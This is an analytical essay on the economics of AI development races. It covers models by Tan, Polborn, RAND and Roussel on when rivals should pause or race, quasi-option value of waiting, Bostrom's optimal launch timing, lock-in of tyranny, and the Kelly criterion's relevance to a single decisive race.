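The left-hand side is the gain from deploying first if we ignore the catastrophe, which is 7 in the example. The right-hand side is the added risk times the loss from a catastrophe. When r′ = r, the right-hand side is zero and Tan's result follows. When r′ = 0, the party should deploy only if V exceeds V_S, which is also the threshold Tan derives for a nuclear first strike. So the same theory covers nuclear deterrence with a different value of r′.

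If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the party in the example should hold back when doing so would lower the risk by more than 7 percentage points. If the loss would be 1,000, a reduction of more than 0.7 points is enough. The size of the catastrophe matters a great deal whenever restraint lowers the risk.

Restraint could work under Tan's own assumption that the chance of misalignment falls exponentially with research time. If ten years of research bring it down to 15%, another 3.3 years would bring it down to 8%. If one side's restraint led its rival to take those extra years, both sides would face the lower risk, and restraint would be worthwhile even if the loss from a catastrophe were only 100. If the loss were 1,000, a delay of three months would be enough.

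Whether a rival would take the extra time is an empirical question. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which implies that restraint should make them less likely to. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals respond only to restraint they can see and trust.

Whether a shared catastrophe deters racing also depends on whose system can cause it. Tan's model ends when the first system is deployed, so only that system can cause a catastrophe. If the loser later deploys its own system with an independent 15% risk, the two systems together carry a risk of about 28%. Racing then adds almost 13 points to the risk, and the party in the example should hold back even if its rival is certain to race.

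### Parties who think they are safer than their rivals

Tan lets the two risks differ in one case, where a party believes that its own system is safer than its rival's. The party then has an added reason to deploy first, which he calls a saviour premium, equal to the difference between the two risks multiplied by D. If a party estimates its own risk at 15% and its rival's at 20%, and a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the premium is 5 and the party deploys once the prize is worth 5.9 instead of 11.8. If the loss were 200, it would deploy a system with no economic value to keep the rival from deploying first.

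Tan cites the founders of several leading AI companies as examples of this reasoning. Two rivals can both think this way, although at least one must be wrong, and the one that fears catastrophe more will hurry more. By the same formula, a party that admits its own system is more dangerous than its rival's has a reason to let the rival go first, and that reason gets stronger as D grows. Parties seldom admit this, perhaps because people who think their party's precautions are inadequate tend to leave.

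Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster short of extinction, would do little to slow the race. It would raise everyone's estimate of D, which cancels, and might even speed up a party that thinks itself safer than its rivals. But a warning shot can also change beliefs about r. In the example, raising the risk from 15% to 30% lifts V_P from 11.8 to 14.3, a modest deterrent. More importantly, a warning shot can change what each side expects the others to do. The training pauses after the attack on Hugging Face lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence against his prediction, but they show that companies respond to more than a fixed set of payoffs.

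One way to stop the cancellation is to penalize the leader alone. Tan proposes that developers post collateral before they deploy and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. He calculates that the collateral must be worth 2D to match the planner's choice, because a planner who cares about both sides counts the catastrophe twice. Collateral of D is enough to close the suicide region as Tan defines it when the winner takes everything, because the leader then deploys only if its own expected payoff, before the penalty, is positive. Neither sum is affordable if D is the cost of human extinction, as he acknowledges, but collateral could deter deployments that risk a smaller disaster. His other proposal is to share the prize, which acts on S instead of D.

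### Whether concave utility changes the result

Risk neutrality is a strange assumption about parties that face extinction, but dropping it doesn't remove the cancellation effect. If the risk is r whoever deploys, going first instead of second adds

(1 − r) × (u(win) − u(lose))

minus the cost of deploying. This is positive for any utility function that ranks winning above losing, however sharply it curves, if deploying costs little. A party with concave utility may gain much less from winning, but its fear of extinction still can't hold it back, because it expects the same extinction risk either way.

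The curvature of utility matters when waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, in the running example, that the loser stays at today's consumption and, as in Tan's model, that a party wins if it deploys and loses if it waits. If deploying costs little and carries a 15% risk, a party with gamma = 2 should wait only if that would cut the risk below 0.8%. A party with log utility should deploy even if waiting would remove the risk entirely.

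### When the most reckless player sets the risk

The cancellation effect is just as strong in Polborn's model, even though all the players deploy a system and then compete. Each player chooses how much freedom to give its AI. More freedom makes the AI more useful in the competition, but above some unknown level it causes a catastrophe that kills everyone. Only the highest level that anyone chooses affects this risk, so a player who stays below it lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

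In equilibrium, every player therefore chooses the same level, even if some care far more than others about winning. The player who values winning most sets that level, because the others raise their own to match. Polborn's π measures how much a player values winning, as the gain from winning divided by what a loser would lose in a catastrophe. A player's attitude to risk enters the model through π. Under the assumptions of the running example, and if the loser stays at today's consumption, π is 0.17 at gamma = 2 and 1.15 under log utility.

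Polborn works out a case in which the risk rises in proportion to the freedom the players allow. In the safest equilibrium, the risk of a catastrophe is

1 / (1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ))

where N is the number of players and α measures how much an advantage in strength helps. We can take α = 3, at which a player whose system is twice as strong as its only competitor's is eight times as likely to win. Two players with gamma = 2 then run a 10% risk, and two with log utility run a 35% risk. If one of each kind compete, the risk is also 35%. The cautious player gains nothing from its caution, and would accept any agreement that held both of them to 10%.

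The risk rises steeply with α. Polborn gives the example of two players for whom winning adds only a tenth of what a catastrophe takes away (π = 0.1). Their risk is 7% at α = 3 and 42% at α = 30, where a slight advantage in strength nearly guarantees victory. If α is high enough, the only equilibrium is for everyone to abandon all restraint, however little the players value winning.

Total recklessness is an equilibrium at any α, because no player can reduce the risk alone once the others have removed their precautions. The players may still settle on the safest equilibrium. Polborn notes that they will if they choose one after another, since the first can choose a low level of risk and the others have no reason to exceed it.

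### More competitors and less caution

Polborn finds that the risk is highest with two players if π is at most 1. With more competitors, a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins, while being killed is just as bad. In the example with gamma = 2, the risk falls from 10% with two players to 4% with ten.

A later model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, gives the opposite result. Firms in this model divide limited resources between speed and safety. If a fixed pool of resources is spread across more firms, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The results differ because players in the earlier model loosen the limits on a finished technology at no cost, and the most reckless of them sets the risk for everybody, while in the later model every dollar spent on speed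 comes out of the safety budget. The later model seems closer to how AI companies compete today, since they have to divide their researchers and computing power between speed and safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative for a firm, yet firms keep racing. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it "may as well participate". This is Tan's suicide region, reached by adding competitors instead of by making failure worse.

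Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but the critical size also determines whether they raise or lower the chance that AGI proves catastrophic. In a market with few firms, more resources may let each firm spend more on safety as well as on speed. A limit on computing power could therefore make catastrophe more likely in such a market, even though it would delay AGI.

The model supports two remedies that work through the rivals' response. If one firm credibly commits to slowing down, the others should too, and all can end up better off. A public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed could have the same effect on private firms. Both remedies depend on r′ being lower than r, which is also why Tan's version of the race fails.

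### When mutual restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, shows where the cancellation occurs. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a baseline country has only a chance x against an accelerating one. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c.

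Suppose A is 100, B is 0, x is 20% and c is 40. Each cell of the table gives country 1's expected payoff.

| Country 1's choice | Country 2 at the baseline pace | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline pace | 50 | −20 |
| Accelerate | 40 | 10 |

If country 2 accelerates, country 1 pays the 40 whatever it does. The cost cancels, and country 1 should accelerate too. If country 2 stays at the baseline, country 1 can avoid the cost by staying there as well, so the cost no longer cancels. Accelerating would raise its expected prize by 30, which is less than the 40 it would cost. In general, mutual restraint is stable if

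c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If c is lower than that, say 20, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual acceleration. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is higher, they face a coordination game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both stable, and the problem is trusting each other enough to choose restraint.

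Abraham and colleagues treat A, B and c as expected values, so their countries are in effect risk-neutral unless we read the numbers as utilities. They also assume that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two. If two create more, a country that accelerates adds to the danger even when its rival is already accelerating, and if it adds enough, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival does.

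Tan replies that the countries in this model choose before the race begins, while those in his own model are already racing, so each can take the other's acceleration for granted. The models do differ in this way, but whether countries already racing can take each other's acceleration for granted is the point in dispute. Governments and companies can change their pace during a race, and some companies did in 2026.

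When Abraham and colleagues extend the model to many rounds, restraint can become much easier to sustain. In each round there is some chance that AGI arrives. If one country accelerates, the other does the same from the next round on and never stops. Their formula implies that, if interim earnings don't depend on the pace, the shared harm needed to deter racing is the one-shot requirement multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With a 10% chance per round, the threshold falls from 30 to 3. Accelerating then gives a country a head start of only one round, in which AGI probably won't arrive, and commits it to the shared harm whenever AGI does arrive.

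This result can fail for two reasons. A country that accelerates may earn more in the meantime from better AI products, which adds to the temptation. The result also depends on its rival noticing within a round. If the acceleration stays secret for five rounds, the head start lasts five times as long, and AGI has about a 41% chance of arriving during it. Abraham and colleagues therefore put most weight on verification. Cancellation makes the threat that sustains restraint credible, because a country that expects its rival to keep accelerating gains nothing by holding back.

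*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also describes the race as a trust dilemma. They argue that the two assumptions used to justify racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, also make the race too dangerous for such states to want. A further RAND analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

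A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives a simple threshold for the case where neither side builds if both hold back. A party has no reason to break such a pause if the risk of catastrophe is at least

(gain from winning) / (gain from winning + loss from catastrophe)

with both measured against a world in which nobody builds. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. In the running example, it equals the tolerated extinction risk against present conditions, 14% at gamma = 2 and 53.5% under log utility. It doesn't depend on how badly the loser fares, because in a permanent pause nobody loses. The post concludes that fear of a rival's victory can't turn a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear still matters for whether the parties reach the pause at all. The worse it is to be the only one to stop, the surer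 each side has to be of the other.

### How bad a catastrophe must be for two superpowers to pause

A pause would probably end with someone building the technology. Roussel and colleagues model such a pause, after which one of the two superpowers wins safely and the other loses safely. Racing gives a side a speed advantage but a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. If the winner takes everything (W = 1 in their notation), a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. These are utilities, so the model doesn't assume risk neutrality, and C already includes any risk aversion.

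Their parameter σ measures technological uncertainty, and the lower it is, the more reliably a speed advantage leads to victory. At σ = 0.1, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses wins 82% of the time. The table gives the outcomes for one state.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Chance of a safe win | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 50% | 0% |
| Race | Pause | 69.5% | 12.3% |
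| Pause | Race | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Race | Race | 42.5% | 15% |

If the rival pauses, racing adds 19.5 percentage points to the chance of a safe win and 12.3 points to the risk of catastrophe, so the state should pause if C is at least 19.5/12.3, or about 1.6. If the rival races, racing adds 24.3 points to the chance of a safe win but only 2.7 points to the risk of catastrophe, because the rival would probably have caused most of the danger anyway. Pausing is then worthwhile only if C is at least 8.9. The catastrophe term nearly cancels in this case, but a small part remains because a state that pauses sometimes wins safely.

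At parity, both states race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each should pause only if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does. These thresholds depend on the other assumptions, as the next table shows for a winner-takes-all race.

| Case | Lowest C for pausing beside a pausing rival | Lowest C for pausing beside a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1.6 | 8.9 |
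| Speed matters less (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Racing carries a 50% risk | any | 73 |
| Leader, if it would win 73% of equal contests | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Laggard in the same race | 2.8 | 13.4 |

A higher risk makes a joint pause easier to keep but a lone pause much harder to justify, because the model ties speed to risk. A rival that accepts a 50% risk becomes so fast that a state that pauses while the rival races has less than a 1% chance of winning, so pausing barely lowers the risk of catastrophe. If dangerous shortcuts added less speed than the model assumes, a lone pause would be easier to justify.

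When rivals are unequal, it always takes a greater fear of catastrophe to keep the laggard from racing than the leader. If the leader would win 88% of equal contests and C is 2.5, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does, while the laggard should race in the hope of overtaking it. The risk of catastrophe is then about 6%.

### The loser's fate and the cost of catastrophe

Roussel and colleagues treat C as a free parameter. The figure of 6 for a year of life at today's consumption, which comes from the value of a statistical life, gives a way to estimate it. To match their scale, C has to be

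C = (u(lose) − u(catastrophe)) / (u(win) − u(lose))

The numerator is what a loser would lose in the catastrophe, and the denominator is what winning adds. The table applies this ratio to the running example, with extinction as the catastrophe.

| Loser's consumption (today = 1) | Log utility | Gamma = 1.5 | Gamma = 2 | Gamma = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 13 | 70 | 1,300 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 12 |
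| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

A state with log utility races in the main case unless losing would leave it much richer than it is now. At gamma = 2, a state that expects to keep today's consumption if it loses has a C of 6.0, so it should pause if it trusts its rival to pause. The same holds if it expects to keep only half. If it expects to keep only a fifth, C falls to 0.4 and it should race even if its rival pauses. At gamma = 3, a state that expects to keep at least today's consumption if it loses should pause even if its rival races.

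The bottom row is the least reliable. A fifth of today's consumption is close to the death point at gamma = 2 and below it at gamma = 3, where C therefore turns negative, and both death points are implausibly high. With lower, more plausible death points, C would fall less, and some of the states that race in the table would pause. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on these details, because a worse losing outcome always shrinks the numerator and increases the denominator, which lowers C.

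Lost freedom has the same effect as lost income. Subjugation at today's income, which Adsera and colleagues' respondents valued at roughly 5 against 6 for a free life, gives a C of 2.5 at gamma = 2. If the ruler instead made its subjects safe and 100 times richer but still denied them elections, C would be about 12, which is high enough to justify a lone pause. A winner that could promise the losers decent treatment would therefore make its rivals less desperate to win, even before any agreement about AI itself. But the rivals would have to believe the promise during the race, when the likely winner has the most reason to make it and they are least able to enforce it.

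This argument assumes that no share is on offer, so a joint pause only postpones the contest. If pausing together guaranteed both sides 500 times present consumption, the effect of the loser's fate would reverse, and a worse fate would strengthen the case for pausing. At gamma = 2, racing while the rival pauses would bring an expected utility of 5.96 if the loser stays at today's consumption and 5.23 if it keeps a fifth of that, against 7.0 for the share. Under log utility, the figures are 10.1 and 9.8 against 12.2. Even the state that should race in every other comparison should then pause if its rival does.

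## Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

In the analysis so far, each party chooses once between racing and pausing, using its current estimate of the odds. A party that waits may get a better estimate of the odds before it commits. If the step it delays can't be undone, this chance to learn is valuable even to a risk-neutral party.

### Quasi-option value

Suppose a party has a system ready to deploy, with an 85% chance that it is safe, which is worth 1, and a 15% chance that it causes a catastrophe, which is worth −5. Zero stands for life as it is now. (These values are close to the running example at gamma = 2, where winning adds 1 unit of utility and extinction takes away 6.) Deploying today is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 on average. Now suppose the party can first find out for certain whether the system is safe, but the delay reduces the value of success by a tenth. It will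 deploy only if the system is safe, so waiting is worth 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 on average.

If the party could learn nothing by waiting, it would deploy the same doubtful system later, for an average payoff of 0.015. The difference between 0.765 and 0.015 is the quasi-option value, the value of what a party can learn by delaying a step it can't undo. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea for wild land, which nobody can restore after it is developed. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Neither argument depends on concave utility. The party in the example averages its payoffs and still does better by waiting.

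The quasi-option value is 0.75, but delay reduces the gain by 0.085, a tenth of the 0.85 that the party could expect from success, so the net gain from waiting is 0.665. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes the quasi-option value from the value of information in the whole decision, which is the 0.665 here. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on business investment also compares waiting directly with acting now. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how their approach relates to the older concept of quasi-option value.

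The worst outcomes tend to be both severe and irreversible, but the two properties have different effects. Suppose an unsafe system does its damage steadily, and the damage adds up to 5 only if nobody stops it. If the party can switch the system off after a tenth of the harm, it loses 0.5, and deploying at once is worth 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, slightly more than waiting. A mild but permanent failure with a total loss of 0.5 gives the same result. In both cases, the quasi-option value of waiting is 0.075, which is less than the 0.085 lost through delay.

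Risk aversion applies earlier, when the party decides what the outcomes are worth. Under log utility, winning adds 6.9 units and extinction subtracts 6, so scaling success to 1 makes a catastrophe only −0.87. Deploying immediately is then worth 0.72, and waiting is worth less than 0.05 more.

The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the conditions for quasi-option value. It also notes that irreversibility can affect both the benefits and the costs of a decision. In a race, both acting and waiting can have permanent consequences.

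### A rival who may move first

Let h be the probability that a rival deploys first while the party waits. If the rival's system is safe, the party lives on as a subordinate, with a payoff of −0.5. If it is unsafe, the party suffers the same catastrophe as everyone else. Assuming the rival's system also carries a 15% risk, being overtaken is worth 0.85 × (−0.5) + 0.15 × (−5) = −1.175, so waiting is worth

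(1 − h) × 0.765 − h × 1.175

This is more than 0.10 only when h is below about 34%. The table shows how the limit on h changes with how bad subordination is and how much the party learns. The last column is for a test that never rejects a safe system but catches only half of the unsafe ones.

| Payoff under a safe rival | Highest h, perfect test | Highest h, test that catches half |
|---|---|---|
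| 0 (no worse than today) | 44% | 25% |
| −0.5 | 34% | 19% |
| −2 | 21% | 10% |
| −5 (as bad as catastrophe) | 12% | 5% |

Deploying now gives up the chance to avoid a catastrophe. A party that waits risks losing its chance to lead, and perhaps its sovereignty, and may never regain either. So irreversibility is a reason for delay only when delay keeps the party's options open. A party that treats only extinction as permanent will wait too long, and one that treats only defeat as permanent will deploy too early.

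The limit on h also limits how long the party can wait. If the rival has a 20% chance of deploying each year, h reaches 34% after just under two years. If the chance is 50% a year, h reaches 34% after about seven months. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) uses this kind of preemption to explain why the United States and China are accelerating when standard theory predicts delay.

Curvature strongly affects the decision to wait. Suppose a loser stays at today's consumption and suffers no other harm, and delay again reduces the gain from winning by a tenth. With the running example's utilities, a party with log utility should wait only if h is below 5%, while one with gamma = 2 should wait if h is below 49%. Success adds so little to the value of the second party's present life that being overtaken is a small loss compared with a catastrophe.

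Lowering h is therefore valuable in itself. At h = 50%, waiting is worth −0.205, so the party should deploy at once for 0.10. If inspections of the rival's data centres brought h down to 20%, waiting would be worth 0.377. The inspections would therefore add 0.277, almost three times the value of deploying the system today.

### Where the learning comes from

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. The assumption only partly fits AI, because developers have learned much of what they know about their systems by building and using them. If a party would learn nothing while it waited, waiting would be worth 0.015, and the party should deploy immediately.

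Hanemann's later paper adds that some of the standard conclusions change when a decision-maker can develop part of the land instead of all or none of it. AI developers can often do something similar by releasing a system to a few customers first. A partial release is a good way to learn about a system when a small deployment can do only limited harm. But a system capable of escaping its developer's control may do as much harm from a limited release as from a full one, in which case the developer has to learn by testing it in confinement.

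OpenAI learned in this way during its 11-day pause in September 2026. But the knowledge is useful only if it can change the decision. A developer who would deploy regardless of the test results gets the same 0.015 from waiting as one who runs no tests.

The prospect of learning more doesn't always call for more caution, either. The economists Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed this in 2000 with a model in which people consume something that may be harmful, the harm grows with total consumption, and science will later reveal how large the harm is. With CRRA utility, the prospect of better science is a reason to consume less now only if gamma is below 1. Above 1 it is a reason to consume more, because people expect to be able to adjust once they know more. The result is relevant to gradual choices, such as how fast to expand the use of AI in the economy. It doesn't justify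 less caution about a single deployment that might kill everyone, since nobody would be left to adjust.

### An investor's reason to wait

*Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) applies the business version of the theory to AGI. A firm pays a constant, unrecoverable research cost and decides at every moment whether to launch what it has, continue or give up. The profit it could earn by launching jumps up after a breakthrough and down after a backlash, such as the "AI winters" in which funding collapsed. The firm is risk-neutral, so any reason to wait comes from the chance that the next jump will be upward.

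In their solution, the firm should wait to launch until the market value of its AGI reaches β/(β − 1) times what it has spent on research, where β is a number above 1 that depends on how frequent and how large the jumps are. If β is 2, the firm waits until the AGI is worth twice its cost, and if β is 1.5, three times its cost.

More uncertainty can shorten the wait as well as lengthen it. Gries and Naudé find that a firm may prefer to launch an imperfect prototype early, even one with safety risks, if good surprises after launch outweigh bad ones. In their model, a catastrophe matters only to the extent that it lowers the firm's profits, so the firm's best time to launch may be much too early for everyone else. They suggest that governments could threaten those profits to make firms wait until a system is good enough.

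Gries and Naudé also conclude that AGI is probably too slow and expensive for most private firms to develop, which leaves governments and a few very rich companies. They see this as an advantage because fewer developers can coordinate more easily. *Investing in Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, Gries and Dimitri, 2024) returns to how much firms must invest, and for how long. The rising cost of frontier systems supports the prediction that few developers will be able to compete, but rivalry between them may still be intense. Armstrong and colleagues' model shows a high risk of disaster with only two teams.

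### How permanent losing would be

Defeated states have often recovered. The political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler found in the 1970s that the losers of the two world wars returned to their prewar path of economic growth within about two decades. Losses of sovereignty have usually lasted longer. The Soviet Union annexed the Baltic states in 1940, and they regained independence in 1991. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the last of Poland among themselves in 1795, and it regained independence in 1918.

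Each of these countries regained its independence when the state ruling it collapsed or lost a war. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove this way out. A regime could store a detailed digital record of its goals, with many copies and error correction, so that the goals would not drift as they do when one generation of rulers succeeds another. AI systems that shared those goals could apply them to new situations and enforce them. Finnveden and colleagues thought the regime could last for millions of years or longer if it also had no serious rival.

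The argument that AI could make a tyranny permanent is about what would be technically possible, and leaves open how likely anyone is to do it. The regime would have to make powerful AI systems reliably pursue its goals for a very long time, and that ability is also most of what it takes to avoid a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Most of the chance of a permanent tyranny therefore lies in futures where the winner's system is safe. Progress in controlling AI reduces the risk of extinction but could make subordination more durable.

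The more heavily the party discounts the future, the less a longer tyranny matters to it. The table gives the present value, in years, of losing one unit of utility a year.

| How long subordination lasts | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 1% | Discount rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| 51 years (the Baltic states) | 26 | 40 | 50 |
| 123 years (Poland) | 32.5 | 71 | 116 |
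| Forever | 33.3 | 100 | 1,000 |

At a 3% discount rate, Poland's 123 years of subordination are already 97.5% as bad as eternal subordination, so lock-in adds very little to the loss and the hope of eventual liberation is worth almost nothing. A government that discounts at 3% therefore can't use the prospect of a million-year tyranny to justify taking extra risks. At 0.1%, permanent subordination is nearly nine times as bad as Poland's. Russell's argument for surviving under tyranny, that the future may be much better, likewise carries weight only with people who care about a future they won't see.

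### What delay costs people alive today

Waiting also causes irreversible losses, even without a rival, because about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) bases a case for short delays on these deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to play is safe.

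Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. The average remaining life would then be about 1,400 years instead of 40. If the only choice were to launch at once or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

With the option to wait, the question is whether a year of safety work reduces the risk of a launch by more than the year's ordinary deaths cost. Write m₀ for today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ for the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r for the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

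(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile only when the risk is above 18.6%, so a party that faces a 15% risk should launch at once. If safety work removes 50% a year, the threshold falls to 3.4%, and the same party should wait a little over two years. Slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress makes a short wait sufficient. Bostrom finds that the longest waits occur when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

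The table gives the best delay under several of the variations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 20% risk, falling 50% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also, life after launch twice as good | none | 1.9 years | 6.7 years |
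| Also, diminishing value of extra life | 1.1 years | 2.3 years | 8.4 years |

The last row uses CRRA utility for quality-adjusted years of life, with a gamma of 0.26, a typical figure in health economics. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't change the results radically, but a gamma of 0.26 is only mildly risk-averse. In the choice between launching at once and never launching, if quality of life stays the same, it lowers the tolerated risk only from 97% to 93%. A gamma of 0.9 lowers it to 30%, and at 1 the formula breaks down because immediate death becomes infinitely bad, as zero consumption does under log utility. So the conclusion depends on gamma, and surveys about ordinary illnesses may not give the right value for lives of 1,400 years.

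Average life expectancy also doesn't show who dies. Bostrom notes that the risk can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies in the launch. A launch certain to kill nine people in ten would then pass the simple test if it gave the survivors 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 140. It would also pass with a gamma of 0.26. Many people who would accept a 90% risk for themselves would still refuse to sacrifice nine others to benefit a tenth.

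Bostrom counts only people alive today, but says that even very long delays can be best if future generations count too. To illustrate the difference roughly, suppose that humanity has a 0.1% chance a year of dying out from other causes, that a successful AI would end this danger, and that only humanity's survival matters. The launch should then wait until the AI risk is down to about 0.9%. If the risk starts at 15% and falls by a tenth each year, that takes 26 years, whereas someone who counts only people alive today would launch at once. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) reports that risks of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept larger ones.

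In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom, however, says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The analysis also gives a government little reason to race against another. Someone who counts only years of life gains as much from a rival's safe superintelligence as from their own country's, if the winner shares its medicine.

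### Pauses and leads

Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", that is, moving quickly until a system is ready and then pausing before deploying it fully. The pause is useful because researchers can learn much more from the finished system than from weaker predecessors. In one scenario, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then at 25% a year for a year, and much more slowly afterwards. The best pause is about four months if the initial risk is 5%, and 1.3 years if it is 20%. With the 20% initial risk, the party would launch with a remaining risk of about 10%, whereas a party with log utility that can rely on half the prize should tolerate only 5.4% in the running example.

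A developer with a lead can pause without any agreement, because h stays low until a competitor catches up. Bostrom prefers such a pause where possible, since it needs no new authority and ends by itself. But the leading developers are only a few months apart, which may be enough for the four-month pause but not the 1.3-year one, so a developer facing the higher risk needs its rivals to stop too. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle.

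Such an agreement could fail because one side cheats in secret, which raises h again. It could also turn into a permanent ban. Bostrom worries that a body that controls the launch date might keep putting it off. In the worked example, a permanent ban leaves the party with 0, so a pause with a probability x of becoming permanent is worth (1 − x) × 0.765. That is more than the 0.10 from deploying at once unless x is above 87%. The party can accept a much higher chance of a permanent ban than of a rival moving first, because a ban leaves it with the life it has now, while a rival's launch can leave it subordinate or dead.

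## Whether the Kelly criterion applies to a single decisive race

Most calculations about the race need a value of gamma, and the evidence for any particular value is weak. The Kelly criterion seems to offer a way around this problem. A party that follows it stakes the fraction of its wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and so behaves as if gamma were 1. Supporters of the criterion argue that it makes wealth grow fastest over many bets, which is true whatever the bettor's taste for risk. If that argument also applied to an AI race, every party would have a reason to use log utility.

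### The Kelly fraction

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire while bets are still open. The wire is noisy, so the tips are usually right but sometimes wrong. If the gambler stakes the same fraction f of their wealth on every tip at even odds, and wins W bets and loses L, their wealth goes from V₀ to

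V = V₀ × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

Over a long sequence, the share of winning bets approaches the probability of winning, w. The logarithm of wealth then grows at an average rate per bet of

G = w × ln(1 + f) + (1 − w) × ln(1 − f)

A larger stake raises the first term and lowers the second. The two effects balance when w/(1 + f) = (1 − w)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2w − 1. If a win pays b times the stake, the best fraction is w − (1 − w)/b.

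A gambler with a 60% chance of winning at even odds should stake 20% of their wealth on each bet. The table compares this with other stakes after 100 bets. Typical wealth is the wealth after exactly 60 wins, and average wealth is the mean over all possible outcomes.

| Fraction staked on each bet | Typical wealth (start = 1) | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 7.5 | 51 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 2,200 |
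| 100% | 0 | 83 million |

A gambler who stakes everything on each of ten bets has a 0.6% chance of having anything left. Average wealth still grows to 6.2 times the starting amount, because a gambler who wins all ten bets ends up with 1,024 times as much. If the gambler stakes more than about 39% of their wealth on each bet, typical wealth shrinks even though every bet is in the gambler's favour.

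### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly showed that a gambler who stakes the best fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead and stay ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction on the same bets. He said this happens because the logarithms of the results add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and that it has nothing to do with how the gambler values money.

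Kelly wrote that his criterion requires a gambler who can reinvest the winnings and vary the stake. In his example, a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week, without reinvesting, should bet the whole dollar wherever the average gain is highest.

Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) extended the result to strategies that change from bet to bet. He assumed independent repetitions of the same favourable game and infinitely divisible money. As the target fortune grows, no strategy reaches it in less time on average than Kelly's. Any strategy that doesn't become close to Kelly's in the long run falls behind it without limit.

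These theorems describe what happens as the number of bets approaches infinity. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the long run "can be quite long" when the ventures are risky. In the 60% example, a gambler who stakes 20% has about a 70% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 10% after 100 bets, and 94% after 1,000.

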